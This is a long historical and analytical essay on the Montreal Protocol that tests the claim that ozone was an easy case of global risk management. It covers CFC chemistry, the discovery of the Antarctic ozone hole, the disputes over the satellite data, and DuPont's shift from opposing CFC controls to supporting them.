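# The Montreal Protocol as an unusually easy case of global risk management

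## The ozone treaty and the claim that it was easy

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because it is the best-known case of states jointly giving up a profitable technology to avert a global danger. Critics of the comparison reply that ozone was an easy problem because few companies made the chemicals, cheap substitutes existed, a leading producer came to support controls, and instruments could measure the damage. These four features are real, but it is harder to say how much they explain, partly because people mean different things when they call the case easy.

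### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, and it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. When the ozone layer thins, more of that radiation reaches the ground, which raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are industrial gases containing carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists developed them around 1930 for refrigerators, which until then ran on toxic gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs do not burn, react with almost nothing and are nearly harmless to breathe. Manufacturers soon also used them to push the contents out of spray cans, blow bubbles into plastic foam, cool cars and offices, and clean electronic circuit boards.

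The stability that made CFCs so convenient is also what makes them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down and rain does not wash them out, so over some years they drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off a chlorine atom, and two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. In the second, a loose oxygen atom (sunlight keeps producing them at that height) pulls the captured atom off the chlorine. Together the reactions turn an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine can start the cycle again. The cycle pauses when the chlorine reacts with something else, such as methane, and forms a compound that does not attack ozone. By the usual estimate, one chlorine atom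 destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Bromine, which comes from related gases called halons, takes part in similar cycles and destroys far more ozone per atom.

Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. According to NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over the continent, and clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the inactive chlorine compounds back into active ones, and when sunlight returns in spring, much of the ozone disappears within weeks. The result is the "ozone hole", a large region of very thin ozone.

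How long CFCs last and how far they spread also shaped the politics. The most common ones stay in the air for about 50 to 100 years, long enough for winds to mix them through the whole atmosphere. A spray can emptied in Ohio does as much harm to the ozone above Chile as one emptied in Santiago, so no country can protect the ozone above it by acting alone.

The damage also depends on the accumulated stock of gas, which responds slowly to changes in emissions. If S is the stock, E the yearly emissions and τ the average lifetime of a molecule, the stock changes each year by E − S/τ. If emissions stopped, the stock of a gas with a 100-year lifetime would still take about 70 years to fall by half. If emissions stayed constant, the stock would keep rising toward E × τ. In the 1980s the world was emitting the main CFCs several times faster than natural processes removed them, so even halving emissions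 would have left the stock growing.

### From hypothesis to treaty

- 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that chlorine from CFCs would destroy stratospheric ozone. Nobody had yet observed any such loss. Two years later the US National Academy of Sciences judged the hypothesis credible.
- 1978: The United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans.
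- 1985: Twenty countries, among them most of the big producers, signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for joint research and later rules that required no cuts. In the same year British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole.
- 1987: Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September.
- 1990 and after: Meeting in London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production altogether and created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance. In Copenhagen in 1992 the richer members brought their own CFC deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

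The text governments adopted in 1987 was much weaker than its later reputation suggests. They agreed to freeze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them to 80 per cent of those levels from mid-1993 and 50 per cent from mid-1998. For three halons, which firefighters valued because they put out fires without ruining equipment, they agreed only to a freeze, starting in 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay all these limits by ten years. By the arithmetic above, full compliance would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without stopping it.

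Some details of the treaty's drafting mattered more than the size of the cuts. The limits applied to a total in which each gas was weighted by its ozone depletion potential (the harm a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11), so a country could start with whichever uses were cheapest to give up. "Consumption" meant production plus imports minus exports, which officials could calculate from factory and customs records without inspecting equipment such as refrigerators. Limits on trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty gave those countries a reason to join. Members also agreed to review the limits at least every four years, with advice from assessment panels, standing groups of experts who report on the science and on which uses of a chemical have workable replacements. A large enough majority could then tighten the schedule for gases already on the list,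 and the new schedule would bind all members without further ratification.

Twenty-four governments and the European Community signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, and the number of signatories later reached 46. It now has 198 parties, including the European Union. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, describes it as one of the rare treaties that every country has ratified.

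### The state of the ozone layer

At the members' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, said that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. The treaty uses this term for the gases it controls because they destroy ozone, including CFCs and halons. Their levels in the atmosphere are falling slowly, as expected from the stock arithmetic. In the Antarctic stratosphere, levels peaked around 2000, and WMO estimates that they have since declined by about a third, measured against the levels before the hole appeared.

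Recovery dates come from the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a report that international scientists prepare every four years. The latest edition published in full is from 2022. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the full version of the new edition is due at the end of 2026, following its executive summary. The 2022 edition projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts* reported that total ozone in 2024 was above its 2003–2022 average over most of the planet.

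The size of the ozone hole in a single year can mislead in either direction. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Chlorine levels do not change that much from one spring to the next. NOAA attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex. Its account includes an estimate by Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 peak. That comparison is better evidence for the treaty's effect than the area of any one hole, because it holds the weather constant.

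One fairly serious qualification is that the treaty's limits exclude ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces that exclusion to an assumption that only about 0.5 per cent of feedstock production would escape into the air, and concludes that industrial emissions are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reported that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade, with full recovery slipping toward the 2070s. That date may not use the same measure of recovery as the 2040 and 2066 projections, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of the delay. The 99.5 per cent figure presumably excludes feedstock as well.

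### The four features

Each of the four favourable features removes a difficulty that commonly makes international agreements fail. A small number of chemical companies, mostly in North America, western Europe and Japan, made the great majority of the world's CFCs, so governments could regulate factories rather than the hundreds of millions of people who used refrigerators and spray cans. Cheap substitutes meant that hardly anyone had to give up the benefits of CFCs, such as refrigeration and clean circuit boards. Two families of replacement gases, HCFCs and HFCs, took over many uses. HCFCs harm ozone less than CFCs do, and HFCs hardly harm it at all, though both warm the climate.

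DuPont, the largest CFC maker, switched from opposing limits on CFCs to supporting them, which weakened the industry opposition that governments faced at home. Negotiators could cite measurable damage, above all the Antarctic ozone hole, and treaty members could later track that damage to check that the treaty was working.

Academic versions of the claim usually rest on costs and benefits. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the ozone treaty succeeded where the Kyoto climate treaty struggled largely because the United States expected the ozone treaty's benefits to far exceed its costs. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), also stressed the favourable economics, but he gave much of the credit to the trade measures and the payments to developing countries. If the economics explain nearly all of the treaty's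 success, its rules are hardly worth copying for a harder problem. On Barrett's account, however, the rules contributed to that success by changing each country's incentives.

The features also differ in when they became true. The number of producers was an established fact in 1987, but the price of substitutes for most uses was still a forecast, and DuPont's support was recent and partial. A critic who lists all four as preexisting conditions may be mistaking some of the treaty's results for its causes.

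### Three meanings of "easy"

The critics might mean that the problem looked easy to the people negotiating in 1987. The record gives some support for this. The American government already had an official estimate that ozone loss could cause over 150 million additional skin cancers and more than 3 million deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. Governments rarely see harms so large compared with the cost of preventing them, which in this case was the cost of new refrigerants. The American CFC industry had also accepted the idea of international limits in 1986.

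Most of the other evidence from the time suggests that agreement was difficult. The United States entered the talks wanting to phase out CFCs almost completely, the European Community wanted little more than a cap, and they settled on a 50 percent cut. The Vienna Convention two years earlier had contained no cuts at all. Nobody could yet buy a drop-in replacement for the CFC in a household refrigerator. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, stressed in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that governments accepted real costs before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole. He had an obvious interest in the achievement looking difficult, but the weak text of 1987 supports his account. If negotiators had known how cheap a full phase-out would be, they would have had little reason to stop at half.

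Another claim is that the case only looks easy now. Within five years members had moved from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out with an early deadline, after companies had begun looking for alternatives in earnest. If the limits prompted that search, the treaty helped to produce the cheap substitutes. But the alternatives may always have been within easy reach, and companies may have had no reason to pursue them until a law forced them to. In that case the problem was easy and only looked hard. To test the two explanations, one can compare the costs that industry and government expected for each use before the controls with the actual costs afterwards. The answer may differ between spray cans and refrigerators.

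The remaining sense of the claim is that ozone was easier than the usual global hazard. It was plainly easier than climate change, since most of the world economy ran on fossil fuels in 1987 and only a few parts of it depended on CFCs. This is consistent with the view that the negotiators in Montreal faced a hard choice under real uncertainty. But climate change is a single, extreme comparison, so it cannot establish what is usual. There are closer comparisons in the treaty's later history, when the same members used largely the same institutions on gases for which the favourable features were weaker. One of these gases was methyl bromide, a fumigant that fruit and vegetable growers had trouble replacing.

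## The Antarctic ozone hole: what was measured, and when

Measurable damage is the favourable feature that is easiest to oversimplify. British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs were causing the hole. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, says the discovery "led directly" to the treaty. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the sustainable-development think tank IISD, says the treaty was "spurred on" by it. The order of events fits these accounts, but they also require negotiators to have believed that CFCs were the cause.

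### The record from Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey has measured ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since 1956. Its observers use a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares the strength of sunlight at pairs of ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one wavelength of each pair much more than the other, so the ratio gives the total amount of ozone overhead. Scientists express that total in Dobson units, each equal to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. The 300 units that were normal at Halley in October would make a layer three millimetres thick.

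Gordon Dobson, who designed the instrument, expected ozone at Halley to follow the same seasonal pattern as at Spitsbergen in the Arctic. In the first spring, 1956, the September and October values were about 150 units lower than he expected, and he suspected a faulty instrument until the same thing happened a year later. The polar vortex lasts longer in the south and keeps spring ozone low until it breaks up in November. The 1956 readings therefore showed the normal Antarctic spring level, though people later cited them as proof that the hole already existed before CFCs could have caused it. The hole is a further fall below 300 units, and without the early measurements no one could distinguish it from the normal level.

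Farman (1977), in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*, found that the survey had used inconsistent constants for its different instruments, and recalculated the data to give a consistent series. Jonathan Shanklin, who joined the survey that year, inherited a backlog of readings on paper. For an open day, he compared recent values with those from a decade or more earlier, hoping to reassure visitors that Concorde and spray cans were doing no harm, but the recent values were lower. As he worked through the backlog, he found that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s.

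*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, *Nature*, 1985) reported the fall in ozone. By 1984, October ozone over Halley was about two-thirds of its earlier level. Estimates of the loss vary somewhat with the years compared. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) put it at about 30 per cent, and Benedick later gave 40. All of these are much larger than the forecasts of the time, which had global ozone falling by about 1 per cent a decade.

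Farman and colleagues argued that the winds had apparently not changed, and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. They had no measurements of chlorine chemistry above the station, only a theory and the fact that spring ozone had fallen over the same years that CFCs rose. That was a good reason to investigate, but it did not establish that CFCs were the cause, because many things rise or fall steadily over a decade.

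### The satellite readings

Many accounts add that a NASA satellite had recorded the hole all along but software discarded the low readings. The Lawrence Hall of Science's teaching text *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* includes a version of this story, and Benedick (2005) told it to a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*.

Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the data at NASA, report in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the processing software flagged very low ozone values but did not delete them. The data came from the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS), an instrument on the Nimbus-7 satellite, which had been in orbit since October 1978. To convert the instrument's ultraviolet readings into ozone totals, the software used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, covering totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. Results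 far outside that range were unreliable, so the software flagged any value below 180 units as a possible error.

The team was processing data about nine months late, so it reached October 1983 in the middle of 1984, when the number of flags jumped. The ageing satellite might well have developed a fault, so the team compared its readings with the only Antarctic ground data it had, from the South Pole. The South Pole station had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. The station's readings were wrong because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew that yet. Correct readings arrived from the Pole in October 1984 and agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted an abstract on the low values to a conference in Prague the following August, and the British paper came out between the submission and the conference.

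Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team. Farman was much more critical, saying in an oral-history interview that NASA had been flagging most of the October data and that nobody was looking at the flags. The team's abstract is strong evidence against his account, since they submitted it five months before his paper appeared. Gavin Schmidt reviewed the documents in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) and blamed poor communication between research groups. In a letter included in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), McPeters traces the myth to a colleague's wrong answer on the television programme *Nova*.

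The popular story is partly true. The people who wrote the software had assumed that very low ozone was implausible, and this slowed acceptance of the low readings. Kleespies, in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalled that the program for an earlier satellite also rejected values below a limit he believed was 200 units.

UKRI cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty would have come five to ten years later if the three British authors had not found the hole when they did. Schmidt thinks that NASA, the South Pole group or Japanese scientists (who at a 1984 conference had already reported low readings from their own station) would have announced it soon afterwards, with similar effects on the talks. The Prague abstract makes Schmidt's view much more plausible. NASA was only about three months behind, so a five-year delay would have required its presentation to go unnoticed.

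### Signing before the cause was settled

| Date | Measurements | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention and plan to complete a protocol within two years |
| May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the Halley Bay results | |
| November 1985 | The *New York Times* prints a NASA map of the hole | |
| December 1986 | | Formal talks on the protocol begin |
| August–September 1987 | Research aircraft fly into the hole | Governments adopt the protocol on 16 September |
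| 30 September 1987 | Scientists announce the first results of the flights | |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports | |
| June 1990 | | Members agree in London to end CFC production |

In 1985 scientists had three explanations for the hole. Chlorine might be destroying the ozone, or ozone-poor air might be rising from below. The third possibility was that the peak of the solar cycle had produced extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed ozone. Bowman (1986) read the satellite data as a sign that changes in circulation had contributed to the loss, although Farman and colleagues had found no such change in their own records.

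Chemists also had to explain how chlorine could destroy ozone so fast. Farman and colleagues suggested reactions that turned out not to be the main ones. Scientists now accept the explanation proposed by Solomon and colleagues, that the main reactions take place on polar cloud particles.

The three theories predicted different mixtures of gas inside the hole. If the sun was responsible, nitrogen oxides should have been unusually abundant. If air was rising, it should have brought up gases that are common lower down, such as nitrous oxide. If chlorine was responsible, chlorine monoxide (ClO), which forms in the ozone-destroying cycle, should have been abundant. A ground expedition in 1986 found little nitrogen dioxide and a lot of active chlorine. In July 1987 one research team wrote in *Nature* that its observations left little doubt that chlorine was directly involved. By the time of the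 final talks, the evidence supported the chlorine theory much better than the other two, but some specialists still did not accept it.

The decisive measurements came from the Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment. NASA flew two aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile, a DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane that could reach the hole at about 18 kilometres. James Anderson of Harvard and his colleagues had built an instrument for the U-2 that measured chlorine monoxide in flight. In late August it recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide as the aircraft entered the vortex, where ozone was still fairly high. By mid-September much of that ozone had gone, and ozone levels fell closely in step with rises in chlorine monoxide, even over short distances. The best-known flight was on 16 September, the day governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

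The chlorine monoxide was there before the ozone disappeared. That sequence is hard to explain by a movement of air, and it counts heavily against the two changes having a common cause. Organisers announced preliminary results two weeks after the signing, so the negotiators in Montreal did not have them.

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that NASA had organised with other agencies, published a review of the ground and satellite measurements. Benedick told the Senate that it implicated CFCs and halons "beyond dispute", but the sociologist Grundmann, in a comparison of ozone and climate policy (*Ozone and climate governance*, 2018), maintains that the panel agreed on a global decline in ozone but not on its causes. The panel's summary supports Benedick on Antarctica, where it concluded that the evidence strongly indicated man-made chlorine as the main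 cause of the loss. It supports Grundmann on the northern middle latitudes, where it found that ozone had fallen by roughly 2 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986 but said only that CFCs might be wholly or partly responsible.

### What the negotiators knew and said

Benedick has consistently said that the hole was left out of the official talks. He told the Senate that most scientists considered it an anomaly because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. The American delegation also had a tactical reason to leave it out. If the delegation had based the case for controls on Antarctica and the hole had then proved natural, opponents could have used the mistake against the whole treaty. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a detailed history of the negotiations, Edward Parson found that the surviving records are consistent with Benedick's account.

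Although the hole was off the negotiators' agenda, Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international ozone assessment, showed delegates satellite pictures of it. He later told Grundmann that the pictures had made an impression, especially on the European Community's delegates. One participant compared the hole to evidence that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it. The public had seen the pictures too. American public television broadcast the *Nova* documentary *The Hole in the Sky* in February 1987, and it aired in Britain on 3 September, less than two weeks before the signing.

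These recollections are good evidence that delegates knew about the hole, but they cannot show how much it changed any government's position. People who remember a successful negotiation may also give striking images more weight than they had at the time. Bhartia and McPeters had reason to claim influence for their own maps, yet they concede that the hole arguably had no direct effect on the signing.

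### Expert consensus, commercial interest and a memorable picture

Even if the hole did not produce the 1987 agreement, the science might have done so in another way. Peter Haas, an American political scientist, made that case in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He credited an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and a view of what to do about it. Its members included atmospheric scientists and officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN Environment Programme, and they used their positions to press for controls before the evidence was complete. Benedick mostly agrees. He calls an accepted body of data the prerequisite for a deal and points to an assessment that about 150 scientists from several countries began preparing in 1984. That consensus covered the theory and the models but not the cause of the hole.

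Grundmann doubts that scientific agreement drove the policy. He objects to what he calls the linear model, in which experts reach a consensus and governments then act on it, and he notes that the Ozone Trends Panel reached its consensus after the treaty. He thinks commercial interests mattered more. American companies had already lost most of their spray-can market to domestic regulation and wanted their European competitors to face the same limits.

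Science alone does not easily explain the transatlantic split. American and European officials had the same international assessment, but for most of the talks they drew opposite conclusions from it. Haas's argument could still hold if the experts had better access to some governments than to others, which seems likely. Benedick recalls that his delegation once came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC maker. But then scientific consensus mattered only where officials were willing to listen, and Haas's argument would still need to explain why American officials were. Grundmann's commercial account helps explain that, but not why anyone proposed limits on CFCs in the first place, which depended on the theory of 1974.

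Public alarm is another possibility. In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the Canadian sociologist Sheldon Ungar asked why people grasped the ozone problem so much more readily than climate change. He argued that films and video games had already taught them that a shield keeps out deadly rays and that a hole in the shield lets them through. People could follow this without knowing any chemistry, and the harm it threatened was cancer. Grundmann makes the related point that the hole focused attention because it was so unexpected. Before 1985, people had pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin.

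The word "hole" exaggerates, because some ozone always remains, but the exaggeration probably helped the idea spread. Ungar's argument is a better explanation of public understanding than of the treaty text. Press coverage of ozone grew in 1986 and 1987 but remained modest compared with coverage of other environmental and technological news, such as the Chernobyl disaster.

### The 1987 deal and the later tightening

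The timetable is the best evidence that the hole did not produce the 1987 treaty. Governments had already agreed in March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared, to work towards a protocol within two years. The treaty's terms also look like a response to the older forecasts. A 50 per cent cut spread over more than a decade fits a danger of slow, global thinning some way off, and makes little sense as a response to a third of the ozone over Antarctica disappearing every spring. The hole may have made European governments readier to accept some cut, and without it the figure might have been lower than 50 per cent, though the records are not enough to determine how much lower.

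Measurement explains the later tightening much better, because the new findings led to a specific target. According to Benedick, the hole had opened once chlorine over Antarctica passed about two parts per billion, and by 1988 the level was three and rising. Stabilising chlorine at that level would have left the hole in place permanently. Closing the hole required chlorine to fall back to two, so anyone who accepted that CFCs were causing it had to accept that a 50 per cent cut was not enough. In an earlier account of the treaty, Benedick likewise wrote that governments moved rapidly to strengthen it once the "smoking gun" was proven in March 1988.

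Industry's position changed along with the measurements between 1987 and 1990. DuPont announced within weeks of the panel's report that it would stop making CFCs, and companies were getting closer to workable substitutes. A government that read the report in 1988 therefore faced a larger danger and, quite possibly, lower costs. Still, the critics' fourth feature was only partly in place when governments made the original agreement. They agreed to the first cuts mainly because of a forecast, before there was proof that CFCs were causing measurable damage.

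### Why the damage was measurable

Recognising the hole depended partly on the Halley record, which began in 1956 for reasons unrelated to CFCs. Without about twenty years of normal October readings for comparison, a reading of 200 units would have been a curiosity. Shanklin has said that the continuous record gave his group its advantage over everyone else. Its funding was precarious, however. Benedick told the Senate that the British government, which then opposed strong controls on CFCs, stopped funding the research in 1985, and that an American chemical industry association made up the shortfall. Continuous measurement later also helped scientists trace illegal CFC emissions to eastern China.

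Scientists also had a hypothesis to test, which Molina and Rowland had published eleven years before the British paper. When the hole appeared, researchers therefore knew which compounds to look for and could build instruments to find them. They had a well-supported cause for the loss in under three years. But they had not known from the theory where or when to look. They had expected the first losses at a height of about 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose, and had given no particular attention to Antarctica.

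The timing of the damage was partly luck. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion before ozone visibly declined, and the decline was then abrupt. The damage could be reversed, though slowly, because sunlight keeps making new ozone as chlorine levels fall. The most severe losses came first over a continent with almost no inhabitants, which gave governments time to act before comparable losses occurred over a large population.

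## DuPont and the other CFC producers, 1974 to 1988

Of the critics' four features, the small number of producers was in place from the start, but DuPont's support for controls came later. The company argued against further limits for twelve of the fourteen years between Molina and Rowland's hypothesis and its own decision in March 1988 to phase out CFCs.

### How concentrated the industry was

The number of CFC producers depends on whether small companies are counted. MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007) uses a typical description, "a handful of large chemical companies". *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy that drew on interviews with company officials, puts the major producers at fewer than half a dozen. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) counts thirteen founding members in the joint programmes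 that CFC makers set up in 1987 and 1988 to test the safety of substitutes. The highest count, 38 companies worldwide, comes from Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, who said they could all be put in one room. A reader quotes him beneath Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. The totals are compatible, because many of the 38 were small. The main producing countries were the United States, Japan, the Soviet Union and four members of the European Community: Britain, France, West Germany and Italy.

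Because the industry was so small, its output was easy to count. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) gave the UN Environment Programme yearly output figures for the two main CFCs going back to 1931. An accounting firm had compiled the figures from companies' reports.

According to Smith (1998), DuPont had half of the American CFC market and 27 per cent of the world market in 1985. It was also the only big producer with a strong position in the United States, Europe and Japan. Factories in the United States made about 30 per cent of that year's world output of 2.28 billion pounds (roughly a million tonnes), according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. If DuPont's share of American production matched its share of the American market, its American plants made about 15 per cent of the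 world's CFCs, and roughly two-fifths of its output came from plants abroad.

CFCs were a minor product for DuPont, bringing in about $600 million a year, or 2 per cent of its sales. They also made little profit; Smith puts after-tax operating income at 1.6 per cent of CFC sales in the late 1970s and 3 per cent in the early 1980s. The patents had expired in the 1940s, the industry had more factories than it needed, and large customers could insist on discounts.

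### The pledge and the lobby

DuPont responded to the 1974 hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone with an advertisement in the *New York Times* on 30 June 1975. It promised to stop making the chemicals "should reputable evidence show" that they endangered health by depleting ozone, and its officials told Congress much the same. The wording left DuPont to judge which evidence was reputable. *Du Pont*, a campaign paper by Greenpeace, a determined opponent of the company, reports that a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman two weeks later calling the theory "a science fiction tale". Maxwell and Briscoe give a different picture of the chairman, Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who thought the chemical industry's habit of fighting every environmental law was counterproductive. He had DuPont help draft the law on testing new chemicals, but the company still resisted rules aimed at its own CFCs.

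DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for research, to which it and other companies contributed several million dollars. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs added $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. Consumers began to turn away from CFC spray cans before the research was finished. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The federal ban of 1978 completed the move away from CFCs in American spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and the other American producers lost about a fifth of the world market, while European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

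After that, DuPont insisted that any further controls be international. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules from spray cans to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs altogether. DuPont and other companies responded by founding the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC producers and users. The proposal lost momentum when Ronald Reagan became president in 1981.

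### Why DuPont shelved its substitutes

DuPont had been looking for CFC replacements since the mid-1970s. According to Pielke, it identified HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Falkner puts DuPont's spending on the search at $70 million for the second half of the 1970s. Smith gives $3–4 million a year, which would come to less than a third of that, though they may be counting different things. Both say the effort later lapsed, and Smith says DuPont spent nothing on developing substitutes in the early 1980s.

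DuPont said it stopped work on CFC substitutes because every candidate was either too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs. Greenpeace said it stopped because Reagan's election had removed the threat of regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe also mention that the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. The lower forecasts date from 1982 and 1983, so if DuPont stopped soon after Reagan took office, as Greenpeace says, they came too late to explain the decision, though they made it easier to defend.

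The commercial and political explanations are almost the same. A more expensive substitute could sell only if governments restricted CFCs, so once regulation became unlikely, the substitutes being researched had no likely market. DuPont itself later gave this explanation.

### September 1986 and March 1988

By the mid-1980s, growing CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for lost sales for American spray cans. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to work out how continued growth would affect the ozone layer. Using models like those in the latest international assessment, they found significant ozone loss in nearly every scenario, and senior managers accepted their advice that the world should hold production at its existing level. Steed and the director of the Alliance also believed that strict American rules were inevitable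 unless the industry acted first. DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce support for international limits before announcing its own support.

DuPont gave its reasons in a position statement of 26 September 1986. It still saw no immediate danger from current emissions and stressed that measurements had shown no lasting change in global ozone over twenty years. But all the models now predicted serious ozone losses if emissions grew to three to five times their current level, and nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. DuPont therefore called a worldwide limit "prudent". The statement does not mention the Antarctic ozone hole, although the British paper on it had been published sixteen months earlier. On substitutes, DuPont said that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentive to commercialise them, and that with one, companies could introduce them in volume in roughly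 five years.

DuPont supported a limit on CFCs before it supported a phase-out. During the treaty talks it wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted one of about ten. In February 1988, five months after governments adopted the treaty, three American senators wrote to remind the company of its old promise. Richard Heckert, by then its chairman, replied on 4 March that DuPont stood by the promise but that the evidence did not yet justify dramatic reductions. The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont called for a total phase-out.

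DuPont now said that the treaty was too weak. By its analysis, ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if the Montreal cuts took full effect in five years instead of ten. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company set no date for ending production. DuPont kept making CFCs into the mid-1990s, which Smith regards as a breach of the 1975 promise. The company answered that customers and governments still needed the chemicals.

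### What each explanation predicts

There are four competing explanations of DuPont's conduct. Most of them can account for its change of sides, so the useful evidence is what we would expect under only one of them.

| Explanation | Prediction that the others do not make |
|---|---|
| Profit from substitutes | DuPont invests in replacements before it asks for limits, and later wants faster limits, even national ones |
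| Fear of stricter US-only rules | DuPont's support follows the threat of American regulation, and it prefers a weaker treaty to a stronger national law |
| Fear of lawsuits | DuPont stops or sharply restricts sales as soon as it accepts that CFCs do harm |
| The science | DuPont moves when the evidence changes, whatever the state of regulation, and rivals with the same evidence move too |

Maxwell and Briscoe make the best-known case that profit motivated DuPont. The company expected CFC substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. The substitutes were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and CFCs were such a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner that manufacturers could absorb the increase. But buyers would pay that much only if governments first made CFCs scarce. Greenpeace quotes the head of DuPont's Freon division (Freon was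 its brand name for CFCs) as saying that regulation of a $3 billion world market created "a tremendous market potential".

The dates do not fit the common claim that patents also led DuPont to support regulation. The CFC patents had expired some forty years earlier, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had not influenced them. The HFC-134a process patent is a better candidate, and Pielke finds it "no wonder" that a company holding it supported regulation. But DuPont held it from 1980 and opposed controls for another six years. Pielke also counts more than 20 patent applications immediately before and after the signing of the treaty, as one would expect of a company responding to limits that were already coming.

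Its research budget followed a similar course. DuPont revived its substitute programme in 1986, but according to Smith, its research spending in this business, as a share of sales, stayed below half the company average until 1988. Falkner puts its spending on substitutes at over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. European producers suspected that DuPont had changed its position because of a secret technical breakthrough, but the company's public estimates gave no sign of one. In September 1986 it said substitutes were about five years away, and in March 1988 company officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* said those for refrigeration were still at least five years away.

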